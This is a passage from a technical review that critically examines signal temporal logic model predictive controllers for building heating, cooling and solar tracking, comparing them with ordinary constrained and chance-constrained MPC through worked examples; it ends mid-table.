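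All these biases would inflate an STL controller's savings in the same way. An STL controller that saved 30% in a three-day test on a single floor would have done no better than many ordinary controllers tested under similar conditions.

### Whole-number decisions without temporal logic

Temporal logic can add 0/1 variables to a control problem, but the equipment often requires them already. Zanetti, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Performance comparison of quadratic, nonlinear, and mixed integer nonlinear MPC formulations*, studied a two-room apartment in Milan with underfloor heating. The controller chooses the temperature of the water supplied by a heat pump, and each room has a valve that is either open or closed. The heat pump's efficiency depends on the water temperature, so the natural optimization problem is nonlinear as well as mixed-integer.

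One study compared ten versions of model predictive control (MPC) on BOPTEST, software that runs different controllers on the same detailed building simulation. All ten had a 24-hour horizon, a soft comfort limit and perfect forecasts. Each replanned every 15 minutes through January, solving 2,976 optimization problems. The baseline used a thermostat in each room and adjusted the water temperature to the weather.

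The simplest version chose the heat delivered to each room and ignored the effect of water temperature on efficiency. This made the problem quadratic, and solving it took about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. It kept the rooms far more comfortable than the thermostats did but cost 5% more. The second version assumed that the valves were always open and chose only the water temperature, using an accurate efficiency curve. It took about as long to solve as the first and cost 13% less than the thermostats. Another version let the valves take any position between open and closed, and added a penalty of $u(1-u)$ for each valve position $u$. The penalty is zero only at 0 and 1, so it pushes the valves towards fully closed or fully open without 0/1 variables. This version also cost 13% less than the thermostats. The last version without 0/1 variables rounded the valve positions instead of using the penalty,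 which made the heating switch on and off so often that it would wear the equipment faster.

The other six versions used true 0/1 variables for the valves, with various general-purpose solvers. Two of them matched the 13% saving, and one of these performed best overall, but by an insignificant margin. Average solve times ranged from 2 to 64 seconds per problem, and in two versions the solver failed or ran out of time on around 30% of the steps. Another version kept the apartment no more comfortable than the thermostats did until the researchers had tuned it extensively by hand. Zanetti and colleagues conclude that, in this apartment, the mixed-integer versions had no substantial benefit over the best nonlinear one.

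The two fastest versions used the same forecasts and comfort limit, and neither had integer variables, but one cost about a fifth more to run because it represented the heat pump differently. A like-for-like baseline therefore needs the same equipment model.

Zanetti and colleagues left out mixed-integer *linear* problems because existing solvers already handle them reliably, so their study does not show that 0/1 variables are impractical in general. Most STL controllers produce such linear problems when the building model is linear. Nonlinear mixed-integer problems can also be solved in practice with a tailored method. *A whole-year simulation study on nonlinear mixed-integer model predictive control* (2019) describes a heating and cooling plant with a heat pump, water tanks and a large underground heat store. Its controller solved more than 50,000 of these nonlinear problems over a simulated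 year, roughly one every ten minutes, each fast enough for real-time use. According to Blum and colleagues, an integer linear program switched four rooftop units on and off in a Florida shop. Over a four-month test, it cut energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation by 12% and their peak demand by 18%.

A microgrid, a local network that can have its own generators, batteries and solar panels, needs the same kind of optimization. A generator is either running or not, and a battery either charges or discharges, so an engineer who writes the problem by hand usually includes 0/1 variables. But the savings measured in buildings can't be applied to microgrids, because almost all the trials that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed controlled only heating and cooling. The reviewers call for new trials that coordinate heating and cooling with batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles.

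### Why few buildings use it

The main obstacle to predictive control is the work of setting it up. The Berkeley trial took 239 person-days, according to Khabbazi and colleagues: 70 for preparation, 79 for developing and integrating the model, 30 for the controller software and 60 for deployment. The all-electric house took 190 engineer-days, of which 150 went on one-time tasks and 40 would recur in every new house. If an engineer cost $500 a day and a household spent $2,000 a year on heating and cooling (both invented figures), those 40 days would cost $20,000, and a 16% saving would take more than 60 years to recover that amount.

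The Swiss team similarly concluded that, for offices, the initial investment was probably too high to justify on operating savings alone, though better tools and higher energy prices might change that. New sensors and actuators for their building cost 3,000 to 6,000 francs and weather forecasts 100 to 600 francs a year, but engineering costs were the larger uncertainty. Other projects are cheaper. One commercial trial in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues needed only $975 of control hardware, which the researchers estimated would pay for itself in 13 months of heating. It is hard to know which case is typical because only 13 of the 104 papers discuss costs.

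Blum and colleagues add other reasons: few people have all the necessary skills, buildings record too little data, every building has its quirks, and the industry avoids risk. Even so, a few control companies have begun to sell MPC.

A richer specification language would do little to reduce most of this work, because engineers would still have to install sensors, find missing measurements and fit a thermal model. Automatic translation is also available without temporal logic. The Berkeley team needed 239 person-days even with MPCPy, a free software package that builds the optimization problem after the engineer lists the objective and the limits and marks each limit as strict or soft.

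The language might be more useful for operating rules that involve time. Pergantis and colleagues note that heat-pump makers typically build in minimum running times, minimum rest times and limits on how fast the power may change. A rule that a heat pump must stay on for at least two more steps after it starts is one line in STL. With a variable $b_k$ that is 1 when the pump is on, an engineer can also write it as

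$$b_k - b_{k-1} \le b_{k+1} \quad \text{and} \quad b_k - b_{k-1} \le b_{k+2}.$$

The left-hand side is 1 only if the pump has just started, and the pump must then be on in the next two steps. At all other times the inequalities have no effect. They are harder to read than the line of STL, and automatic translation would make sense for a dozen interacting rules. But one or two such rules are short and need no 0/1 variables beyond those that already describe the pump.

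## Heating a university building by its occupancy schedule

When Raman and colleagues introduced STL control in 2014, their main example was heating one zone of the Bancroft Library at the University of California, Berkeley. The controller had to keep the zone warm whenever people were in it and otherwise use as little heated air as possible. Their 2017 manuscript repeats the study alongside an example on grid frequency. All the control results come from simulations, and the controller never ran the library's heating.

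### A circuit model of one zone

The thermal model treats the building as an electrical circuit. Temperature corresponds to voltage and heat flow to current. Walls resist the flow of heat, as resistors resist current, and both walls and rooms store heat, as capacitors store charge. For a room at temperature $T$, the equation is

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \sum_j \frac{T_j - T}{R_j} + \dot m\,c\,(T_s - T) + q.$$

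$C$ is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree. The sum covers the surrounding walls and rooms, each with temperature $T_j$ and thermal resistance $R_j$. The next term is the heat from the ventilation system, which blows in air at temperature $T_s$ with mass flow $\dot m$ and specific heat $c$. The last term, $q$, is the heat from sunlight, people and equipment. Each wall has a similar equation without the ventilation term.

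The model comes from *Controlling Energy-Efficient Buildings in the Context of Smart Grid*, the doctoral thesis of Maasoumy (2013), one of the co-authors. Maasoumy started with handbook values for the walls and used an optimizer to adjust them until the simulated temperature matched sensor readings from a weekend in October 2010. Maasoumy chose a weekend because the first version of the model left out heat from people, then checked the model against data from the following weekend. In the fitted model, each of the four walls stores 11 to 23 times as much heat per degree as the room does, so the room warms up much faster than the walls. A second version used the outdoor temperature to estimate sunlight and the room's carbon dioxide concentration to estimate heat from people.

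The equation multiplies the air flow $\dot m$, which the controller chooses, by the difference between the supply air and room temperatures. This makes the model nonlinear and harder to optimize, so Maasoumy replaced the difference with a constant. The supply air in the library was at 47 degrees, so the difference is 27 degrees when the room is at 20 and 25 degrees when it is at 22. The heat carried by a kilogram of air therefore changes by only about 8% over that range, and the linear model stayed close to the nonlinear one. An engineer who wrote the constraints by hand would need the same approximation to get a linear program.

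### The rule and the simulation

Raman and colleagues divided time into half-hour steps and gave each plan a horizon of 24 steps, or 12 hours. They held the supply air at a constant temperature, so the air flow was the only thing the controller could change. Every half hour it minimized the total air flow over the horizon, subject to the thermal model, the limits on the flow, and one STL formula:

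$$\text{always within } [0,24]:\quad (\text{occ} > 0) \;\Rightarrow\; (T > T^{\text{comf}}).$$

The signal occ is 1 when the room is occupied and 0 when it is empty, and the controller has its values in advance. $T^{\text{comf}}$ is the comfort temperature, which may vary over the day. The formula sets no upper limit on temperature. The stated aim is to minimize the cost of energy in dollars, but the objective contains no prices, so moving heating to cheaper hours does not reduce it.

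The published result is a plot of temperature, comfort limit, occupancy and air flow over one simulated day. Raman and colleagues describe the building model as simplified. They do not report the controller's energy use or compare it with another controller. Neither publication describes a separate, more detailed simulator, so the controller was apparently tested on the same model it used to choose its actions.

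### From the occupancy rule to temperature bounds

"If occupied, then warm" means "empty or warm", but this "or" needs no 0/1 variables when the schedule is known in advance. A six-step schedule shows why.

The invented room from the first section is at 18 degrees, with 5 degrees outside and a comfort temperature of 20. In this example, people use it at steps 3 and 4, leave for a break at step 5 and return at step 6.

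| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Constraint from the rule | none | none | $T_3 \ge 20$ | $T_4 \ge 20$ | none | $T_6 \ge 20$ |
| Heater power in the half hour before | 0% | 93% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| Temperature (°C) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 20.0 |

The rule "empty or warm" is true at any temperature when the room is empty, so it only requires the room to be warm at occupied steps. The whole formula therefore becomes three temperature bounds. Since the model and the cost are both linear, the problem is a linear program with no 0/1 variables.

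The last two rows show the plan that uses the least heat. It leaves the heater off for the first half hour because some of the heat supplied then would leak away before anyone arrived. It also lets the room cool during the break, which uses 1.5% less heat than holding 20 degrees throughout.

The library problem reduces in the same way. With one zone and a flow that is never negative, total air flow is a linear objective, and the formula becomes one bound for each occupied step in the next 12 hours. The STL controller and ordinary constrained MPC then have the same optimum, by the argument in the first section, so a like-for-like comparison is unnecessary for this rule. At most, the two solvers might return different plans when several tie for the lowest total air flow.

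The reduction works only if the optimizer cannot influence the condition. If the software could also choose which room hosts a meeting, it would control occupancy and would need a 0/1 variable to choose how to satisfy "empty or warm". A rule such as "if the fan runs above half speed, the supply air must be at least 30 degrees" also needs a 0/1 variable, because the controller sets the fan speed.

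*Model Predictive HVAC Control with Online Occupancy Model* (2014) points out that fixed schedules are often inaccurate, and proposes a statistical model of occupancy that is updated with new observations. If a controller plans for the most likely schedule, the rule still reduces to bounds, but some of them will apply at the wrong times, and writing the rule in STL doesn't correct that.

### An ordinary controller for the same zone

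Maasoumy had already designed an ordinary MPC controller for this library zone in the 2013 thesis, also with a horizon of 24 steps. Upper and lower bounds set the comfort band directly, at 20 to 22 degrees during the day and 19 to 23 degrees at night. The objective combined total air flow, peak air flow and a proportional penalty on any slack in the bounds. The whole problem can be written as an LP. The hand-written version covers more than the STL formula, since it includes upper limits and a minimum temperature for the night.

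The thesis compares this controller with the library's existing controls, which opened the air valve fully from 5:00 to 17:00 every day, and with an on-off rule. The on-off rule started the heating when the room temperature fell below the band and cut the flow once the temperature was back inside it.

| Controller | Air supplied in the day (ft³) | Peak flow (ft³ per minute) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
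| Existing controls | 45,360 | 63 | 12.46 |
| On-off rule | 17,520 | 63 | 4.62 |
| Ordinary MPC | 14,870 | 42 | 3.33 |

MPC used 73% less energy than the existing controls, but the on-off rule used 63% less. Most of the saving came from no longer blowing hot air into the room for twelve hours regardless of its temperature. MPC used 28% less energy than the on-off rule, and its peak flow was a third lower. These figures cover one day, the results for the two new controllers are simulated, and MPC had a perfect forecast, so the figures are weak evidence of what the library would have saved over a winter.

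If the STL study had compared its energy use with that of the existing controls, it might well have reported a saving of around 70%, none of it due to the temporal logic.

### What automatic translation saves

Raman and colleagues argue for STL because its specifications can be translated into constraints automatically. They don't claim that it saves energy. The hand-written work they criticize as cumbersome was a controller for the electrical loads on an aircraft, not a heating system.

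Donzé and Raman (2015) describe *BluSTL*, a MATLAB toolbox that produces a controller from a linear model, an objective function and a list of STL formulas. In the tutorial, the output of a simple system must come within 0.1 of a reference signal in at most one second and then stay there for half a second. The user types this requirement as one line. With the tutorial's time steps of 0.2 seconds, the half second could begin at any of six steps. Each of these six alternatives covers three steps, and each step needs an upper and a lower limit. An engineer working by hand would have to write 36 inequalities, add switches to select one of the six alternatives, and redo the work after any change to the deadline or the step length. The toolbox automates this work, in which a person could easily make a mistake.

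The occupancy rule can be written as ordinary constraints, with a temperature limit at each time step when the room is occupied and none when it is empty. The thesis controller and the STL controller both used YALMIP to pass the problem to a solver. YALMIP accepts ordinary inequalities directly, so a loop of a few lines could have replaced the temporal-logic formula.

The first version of BluSTL also supported only linear models with fixed equations, so it could not represent a machine whose behaviour changes when it switches on, such as the heat pump in the first section with its constant draw from fans and pumps. Donzé and Raman list models with this kind of switching as future work, but an engineer who writes a MILP by hand can already include them.

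### Computing time and the price of robustness

The library problem took 4.1 seconds to build and 0.15 seconds to solve. Raman and colleagues note that the software needs to build it only once, before the controller starts. The controller then inserts the current temperatures and forecast at each step. Even if it rebuilt the problem every time, building and solving would take only 4.25 seconds of a half-hour step, so computing time is no obstacle here.

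They solved it with the more expensive of their two translations. The true/false translation, described in the first section, records only whether each part of the formula holds. The robustness translation computes the margin instead, which means that the optimizer has to work out minimums and maximums. To make $r$ equal to the smallest of the margins $m_1, \dots, m_n$, it uses one switch $p_i$ for each margin:

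$$r \le m_i, \qquad r \ge m_i - M(1 - p_i), \qquad p_1 + \dots + p_n = 1,$$

where $M$ is a large number and each $p_i$ is 0 or 1. Suppose the margins are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 degrees. Setting the second switch to 1 would require $r \ge 0.8$, which contradicts $r \le 0.3$. Only the first switch works, and it makes $r$ exactly 0.3.

Applied literally to the library rule, this recipe creates 25 switches for "always" (steps 0 to 24) and two for the "or" at each step, 75 in all. None of them is necessary, because the engineer can guarantee a margin of half a degree by raising each bound by half a degree. The engineer can also find the largest possible margin by maximizing $r$ subject to $r \le T_k - T_k^{\text{comf}}$ at the occupied steps, which is another LP.

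Switches add little computation in the library problem, but they can add a lot in others. In a separate test, Raman and colleagues applied both translations to four formulas over 30 steps. The system was trivial because it had no dynamics and its three signals were the control inputs themselves.

| Requirement | Solving time, true/false (s) | Solving time, robustness (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 stays above a threshold | 0.007 | 0.009 |
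| Signal 1 stays above a threshold and signal 2 below another | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| Signal 1 keeps returning above a threshold by a deadline | 0.006 | 0.136 |
| At some moment signal 1 is above a threshold, and signals 2 and 3 each rise above it soon afterwards | 0.217 | 238.6 |

The last formula took about 1,100 times as long with the robustness translation, although that version had only 2.3 times as many constraints. The robustness version also had to reach a margin of 0.1, so the two problems were not quite the same. The researchers could not identify the cause, but noted that solvers for this kind of problem depend on heuristics, which sometimes fail. A single case can't show how often this would happen. A four-minute solve would still be acceptable for replanning a building's heating every half hour, but not for grid frequency control.

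A less obvious problem with this rule is that robustness does not distinguish between occupied rooms that are more than 1 degree too cold, because the formula combines temperature with an occupancy signal. By the definitions in the first section, the robustness of "empty or warm" is the larger of minus the occupancy signal and the temperature margin. At an occupied step, minus the occupancy signal is −1, so a room 2 degrees too cold and a room 10 degrees too cold both score −1. Relaxing an infeasible problem to accept a robustness below −1 would therefore remove the comfort limit altogether.

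Empty steps also cause a problem. The first number is 0 at those steps, so a cool, empty room scores exactly zero, but the robustness translation requires a score above zero. Taken literally, the rule would heat the room when nobody was in it. Solvers generally treat "above" as "at least", which avoids the problem, and *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017), which models the same kind of room, codes an empty room as −1 instead of 0. An engineer who replaced the schedule with temperature bounds from the start would have neither problem.

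### What the correctness theorem requires

The 2017 manuscript contains a theorem about formulas of the form "always $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ covers only a limited time ahead. Under the theorem, the system satisfies the formula forever if the controller finds a solution every time it replans. For the occupancy rule, each plan keeps the room warm at the next step if the room is occupied then. If the model and the forecast are exact, the room reaches the planned temperature. The controller replans at every step, so the room is warm whenever it is occupied.

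The argument holds only if the forecast is exact, as Raman and colleagues state. Suppose the invented room is at 20 degrees and occupied, and the forecast for the next half hour is 5 degrees outside. The plan that uses the least heat runs the heater at half power, and the room ends at exactly 20. If it is actually 3 degrees outside, the room ends at 19.8 and breaks the rule. Such errors are likely to matter because minimizing heat brings the planned temperature down to the limit, so any forecast that is too warm leads to a violation. Raising the lower bound by a few tenths of a degree would absorb small errors, in ordinary MPC as much as in STL.

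Larger model errors can undermine predictive control. Maasoumy simulated three controllers at different levels of model error: ordinary MPC, a more cautious MPC designed for uncertain forecasts, and a rule-based controller. Each scored best over some range of error on a measure that combined energy and comfort.

The other condition is that a solution exists at every step, which the theorem does not guarantee. The theorem ties the length of the horizon to the deadlines in the formula, and "if occupied, then warm" has no deadlines. Suppose a controller for the six-step schedule above plans only one step ahead. Because the room is empty in steps 1 and 2, the controller leaves the heater off and the room cools to 15.5 degrees. When step 3 enters the horizon, full power can raise the temperature only to 17.5, so no plan satisfies the formula, even though every earlier plan did. The library study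 sensibly uses a 12-hour horizon, which gives the controller time to preheat, but the theorem does not require one that long.

Ordinary MPC has established ways of dealing with this. One is a terminal constraint, which requires each plan to end in a state from which the controller can safely continue. Raman and colleagues mention that theory but rely on a sufficiently long horizon instead. Another is to soften the bounds, as Maasoumy did. Maasoumy's thesis argues that occasional violations are acceptable in buildings, and notes that European standards require the temperature to stay within its range only with a certain probability. A guarantee that holds at every step may therefore be stricter than the occupants need.

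Raman and colleagues propose future work on less exact forecasts. *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* addresses this by planning against an environment that may behave adversarially, again with building climate as an example.

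## Heating a room when the disturbances are uncertain

The STL controller for the Berkeley library needed an exact forecast of the disturbances. Researchers have since relaxed that requirement in two ways. One is to assume only that each disturbance stays within known limits, and to look for a plan that works for every disturbance within those limits. The other is to assume that the probabilities of the disturbances are known, and to accept a small chance that the plan fails.

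### Planning for every disturbance within limits

*Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* describes a search that alternates between two optimization problems. It first finds the plan that minimizes the objective function while satisfying the formula for a short list of possible disturbances. It then looks for the permitted disturbance that gives this plan the lowest robustness. If the plan still satisfies the formula under this disturbance, it works for every permitted disturbance and the search ends. Otherwise, the search adds the disturbance to the list and solves the first problem again.

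In the earlier example of a wrong forecast, half power was just enough to hold the invented room at 20 degrees if it was 5 degrees outside. Suppose the 5-degree forecast can be wrong by up to 3 degrees. The search starts with the half-power plan and finds that it leaves the room at 19.7 degrees if it is 2 degrees outside. Once the search adds that case to its list, the cheapest plan uses 60% power, which keeps the room at 20 degrees or above for every outdoor temperature within the forecast error. If the forecast turns out to be right, the room ends at 20.3 degrees.

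An engineer could skip the search here and solve one linear program for the worst case. In the invented room, as in the library model, colder surroundings always make the room colder, so the worst case for a minimum temperature is the coldest permitted weather at every step. The search is more useful when the worst case is hard to guess, as in the paper's other example, where a car has to cross an intersection while another vehicle speeds up or slows down.

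The paper's building simulation controls the temperature of one room of four, with half-hour steps and a six-hour horizon. One controller was designed to allow for temperatures outside and in the neighbouring rooms that differed from the forecast by up to 3°F. It started heating a step earlier than a controller designed for the forecast alone, and kept the room warmer while people were in it. Its search took fewer than two rounds at most time steps. The simulated disturbance matched the forecast exactly for both controllers. The experiment therefore shows that allowing for forecast errors leads to more heating, but it does not test whether this keeps the room warm when the forecast is wrong.

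The search may also never end, because a temperature can take infinitely many values within a range. Farahani, Raman and Murray (2015), in *Robust Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis*, tried three alternatives on a model of a spring with a damper. The first works out the worst disturbance in advance as a function of the plan. The second draws random disturbances and finds a plan that works for all the samples, which guarantees success only with high probability. The third uses duality, a standard tool of linear programming, to merge the two problems into one. Solving the merged problem took 133 seconds and the original search took 128, compared with 24 for a controller that ignored disturbances. Random sampling took 5,627 seconds and the advance calculation took 14,648.

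### Accepting a small risk

In the 2017 preprint of *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Farahani, Majumdar, Prabhu and Soudjani allow the controller a 10% risk of failure over a fixed period of 12 hours. Each new plan covers only the time left in that period, so it is one step shorter than the last.

The probability that a room is warm at every occupied step is hard to calculate, because it depends on many uncertain temperatures at once. The team instead uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several things going wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each of ten occupied steps has at most a 1% chance of being too cold, the chance that any of them is too cold is at most 10%, no matter how the temperatures depend on each other.

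The preprint first divides the 10% risk equally among the 24 times the controller plans, which gives each plan 0.42%. It then divides each plan's share among the conditions in the formula. If people use the room at ten of the steps, each of those steps gets 0.042%.

Each condition then becomes a linear bound. Suppose that the invented room gains or loses a random amount of heat every half hour, enough to change its temperature by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. A normal variable falls more than 3.34 standard deviations below its mean with a probability of 0.042%. The planned temperature $\bar T_k$, which is the mean, must therefore satisfy

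$$\bar T_k \ge 20 + 3.34\,\sigma_k,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the temperature $k$ steps ahead. One step ahead $\sigma_1$ is 0.2, so the bound is 20.67 degrees. Ten steps ahead, ten random changes have accumulated, although each has faded by a tenth in every later step. This gives $\sigma_{10} = 0.2\sqrt{1 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{18}} = 0.43$ and a bound of 21.44 degrees. These margins do not depend on the heater settings, so an engineer can calculate them beforehand. With a linear cost, the problem is still an LP.

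The table compares this with other ways of setting the margin for the same room. All figures are degrees above the 20-degree limit.

| Assumption about the random change in each half hour | 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead | 24 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.042% risk for each occupied step | 0.67 | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| Normal, 1% risk for each occupied step | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Average zero, never beyond ±0.4, 1% risk for each occupied step | 1.21 | 2.61 | 2.78 |
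| Never beyond ±0.4, no risk accepted | 0.40 | 2.61 | 3.68 |
| Never beyond ±0.2, no risk accepted | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.84 |

The margin for a controller that accepts no risk grows faster with the number of steps ahead, because it allows for a cold disturbance at every step, whereas normally distributed disturbances partly cancel out. One step ahead, however, a controller that accepts some risk can need the larger margin.

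The 1% rows do not divide the 1% among the 24 plans. The team dropped that division in the 2019 journal version because the proof does not need it, which reduces the margins by 30% for normal disturbances. The row for disturbances with only a known range and average uses a more general inequality from the same work. Its margin one step ahead is three times the largest possible disturbance, so an engineer would do better to plan for the worst case at that step.

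The 90% guarantee holds only if the controller finds a solution when it replans. Normally distributed disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so it is not guaranteed to find one. Once the room has been too cold at an occupied step, no later plan can satisfy a formula that requires the room to be warm enough at every occupied step.

### What the 80% saving measures

The 2017 experiment simulated one room for 24 half-hour steps with a known occupancy schedule. The controller's objective was to minimize air flow while also increasing expected robustness. In 200 runs, the room's temperature never fell below the limit while the room was occupied. A controller that used its full 10% failure allowance would have failed in about 20 runs. With no failures in 200 runs, the true failure rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. The controller was therefore far more conservative than required. Repeatedly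 splitting the risk and rewarding robustness both make it more conservative.

The team compared this controller with a robust one, which plans for every disturbance within limits, and with a single plan that the computer never revised. The figures for the two controllers are averages over the runs.

| Controller | Fan energy (kWh) | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a 10% risk | 2.51 | 19.4 |
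| Robust | 12.22 | 33.5 |
| Single plan, never revised | 1,337 | 3.9 |

The paper describes the drop from 12.22 to 2.51 as an 80% reduction. Both controllers had an STL specification, so the gain must come from how they treat uncertainty or from other differences between them, not from the logic. The absolute figures also look doubtful, because 1,337 kWh in 12 hours is an average of 111 kW, which is implausible for a fan serving one room.

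The formula is again "if occupied, then warm", which reduces to one lower bound for each occupied step. Accepting a risk of violation only raises those bounds. Engineers call this chance-constrained MPC, and the preprint cites a 1999 paper on it. Shi and Jones cite several examples of building researchers using it without temporal logic. *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings* (2025) also narrows the comfort band by a safety margin, and permits less risk for equipment limits than for comfort.

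The STL controller plans a fixed list of settings, but some of the work on ordinary constrained optimization also plans how to respond to deviations. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) compares the two kinds of plan on a simulated room with heating and cooling. Under a fixed plan, the predicted uncertainty accumulates, so the controller has to stay far from the lower comfort limit. A feedback rule lets it plan closer to the limit at the same level of risk. In the invented room, a rule that corrected each deviation in the following half hour would keep the standard deviation at 0.2. The bound ten steps ahead would then be 20.67 degrees instead of 21.44, provided the heater had enough spare power.

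Measuring fan energy also makes the difference look large, because fan energy grows with the cube of the air flow. If both controllers ran the fan steadily, an 80% reduction in fan energy would correspond to only 41% less air. The controllers might even have moved the same amount of air, since a fan that runs at 2.2 times the flow for less than half the time moves the same volume and uses almost five times the energy. The heat in the air depends mainly on its volume, so the saving in heating energy could be anywhere from 41%, in the first case, to nothing, in the second.

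The two controllers also planned for different disturbances. In the simulation, the disturbance to each temperature in the model had a standard deviation of 1 degree. Normally distributed disturbances are unbounded, so the team restricted them to between −1 and 1 degree for the robust controller, which leaves out about a third of them. By the preprint's formulas, the controller that accepted a 10% risk had to aim at least 2.6 degrees above the limit for an occupied step half an hour ahead, while the robust controller needed a margin of only 1 degree. The team attributes the robust controller's higher energy use to greater caution, but it was less cautious than the other controller when planning half an hour ahead.

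Worst-case margins grow faster over a long horizon, as in the table for the invented room, and this may account for some of the difference. The team does not state what the robust controller minimized, so the objectives may also have differed. It also does not report how often that controller kept the room warm, so we cannot compare the two controllers' energy use at equal comfort.

### The journal version reports 18%

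The 2019 journal version of *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* reports an 18% reduction in fan energy, compared with 80% in the earlier version. The team had changed the experiment, which now covered 23 hours and used disturbances uniformly distributed between −1.5 and 1.5 degrees, so a robust controller could plan for the whole range. If the fans run steadily, an 18% reduction in energy corresponds to about 6% less air.

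The requirement was also more elaborate. The room had to stay between 66 and 72°F at all times. Once people arrived, it had to come within 1 degree of 68°F in at most two steps and stay there until they left. The formula for this uses "eventually" and "until", but the known schedule again makes 0/1 variables unnecessary. Entering the narrower band at the third occupied step is the least restrictive option, because a room that enters earlier and stays there also satisfies the bounds from that step on. This condition therefore reduces to bounds of 67 and 69°F from the third occupied step until people leave.

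The team's general translation does not use this shortcut. It splits "eventually" into separate cases by when the condition first becomes true, and requires each case to contribute an equal share of the probability. With three permitted steps and a 90% target, each case needs a probability of 30%, although making one case nearly certain would be more sensible. The team notes that unequal shares would be less conservative, but says that optimizing them makes the constraints nonlinear and the problem much harder to solve as formulas grow.

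Automatic translation could still help with a complicated formula, since dividing a risk among dozens of nested conditions by hand is tedious. For this formula, it probably made the problem harder than necessary. The translated chance constraints were infeasible in 6.5% of the 200 runs. The team reports that the room still met the requirement in those runs, and credits the robustness term in the objective. This is a practical use for robustness, although an ordinary controller could achieve the same thing with a penalty on slack.

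As published, the model changes the room temperature by a random amount of up to 1.5 degrees every half hour, after the controller has chosen the air flow. No controller could keep the room within 1 degree of its target for more than about two-thirds of the steps, yet the team reports success in every run. The simulated disturbance was presumably smaller than described, so the 18% figure is also uncertain.

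No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared an STL controller with ordinary chance-constrained MPC on the same building model at the same level of risk. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) models five rooms in a ring that exchange heat with each other and with the outside. The STL formula requires every room to stay between 16 and 24°C for six hours, and between 18 and 22°C from the third hour to the fourth. Both requirements are plain temperature bounds. According to the analysis, the building can tolerate fluctuations of up to ±0.4017°C in the outdoor temperature. The building's equation has no term for heating or cooling, so the example has no controller to compare with a baseline.

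## Letting homes leave the comfort band briefly to use solar power

The comfort rules in the last two sections reduced to temperature bounds because a known schedule determined when each bound applied. *Signal Temporal Logic Control for Residential HVAC Systems* (Wu, Olama and colleagues, 2020), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses a rule that doesn't reduce in this way. The indoor temperature may leave the comfort band for a short, preset length of time, and the controller chooses when. The controller switches household heating and cooling units on or off to try to match their consumption to the output of local solar panels.

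Letting homes leave the comfort band briefly is meant to keep surplus solar power off the grid. If the panels in a neighbourhood generate more than the houses use, the surplus flows back into the grid and can push the voltage too high. A battery could store it, but batteries are expensive. Cooling a house a little more than usual has a similar effect, because the air conditioner uses the surplus now and runs less later.

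### The Oak Ridge controllers

The abstract of *Signal Temporal Logic Control for Residential HVAC Systems* describes a model predictive controller with a signal temporal logic specification and reports that the controller followed solar output better in simulation. The abstract does not state how much extra energy the homes absorbed, how many minutes they were allowed outside the comfort band, or what temperatures they reached.

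Other publications from the laboratory describe the ordinary controllers it built for the same task. *Frequency Analysis of Solar PV Power to Enable Optimal Building Load Control* (2020) uses a linear model of how outdoor temperature, sunlight and indoor heat sources affect the temperatures of a house's room air, interior wall surfaces and exterior wall cores. The solar data come from a 13-kilowatt array at the laboratory, measured every second for a year. About 98% of the energy was in variations with periods longer than roughly 15 minutes, which on/off units can follow. The STL study may have used a different model or data.

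*Dynamic Building Load Control to Facilitate High Penetration of Solar Photovoltaic Generation* (Kuruganti, Olama and colleagues, 2021) reports on a three-year project that involved all five of Wu's co-authors. One simulation covered 100 houses for a day in ten-minute steps, with a comfort band of 22.5 to 23.5 degrees. An ordinary MPC controller kept each house within its band and penalized the squared difference between the units' total power and the solar output. An open-source solver needed less than a quarter of a second per step. The units switched on and off almost twice as often as under thermostats, which the team considered acceptable.

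In another simulation, with 45 houses and a wider band, the problem became infeasible when the available solar power did not suit the number of houses. The team temporarily removed the temperature limits, which improved the tracking but left no limit on how far or how long a house could leave its band. Capping the time outside the band is a sensible improvement.

Another way to absorb more solar power is to include more houses. An earlier paper from the laboratory, *Model Predictive Control of Building On/Off HVAC Systems to Compensate Fluctuations* (2018), reports good tracking in simulation without sacrificing comfort, if the number of units is right. Letting homes leave the comfort band is therefore likely to help most where few houses take part.

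The laboratory has also controlled real equipment, but the field tests that Kuruganti and colleagues describe used ordinary MPC. The controller ran six rooftop cooling units at a church sports centre in Knoxville through commercial thermostats. The first eight tests lasted two to four hours each. The solar signal came from stored records, and the team estimated power use by counting the running units. The units followed the general shape of the signal within a band of 68 to 74°F, more than three times as wide as the band in the 100-house simulation. In another test the following spring, a supervisor had to step in to keep the temperature within limits because the model was imprecise and the building responded slowly.

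### The rule in ten-minute steps

Suppose the rule allows at most two consecutive steps outside the band. This is the same as requiring at least one step inside the band in every three consecutive steps. In STL, the formula is

$$\text{always, eventually within } [0,2]:\quad 22.5 \le T \le 23.5.$$

"Eventually" can be satisfied at any one of the three steps. The step isn't fixed in advance, and the best choice depends on the available sunlight.

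A hypothetical house shows how much the choice of rule matters. In each ten-minute step, the house cools by 0.3 degrees with its cooling unit on and warms by 0.6 degrees with it off. The unit draws 3 kilowatts, or half a kilowatt-hour per step. Spare solar power can meet all of the unit's demand in the first three steps, half in the fourth, and none in the last two. The house starts at 23 degrees and must return to 23 after an hour, so every plan needs four steps of cooling. The table gives the plan that uses the most solar power under each rule.

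| Comfort rule | Unit | Temperature after each step (°C) | Solar energy used (kWh) | Grid energy used (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
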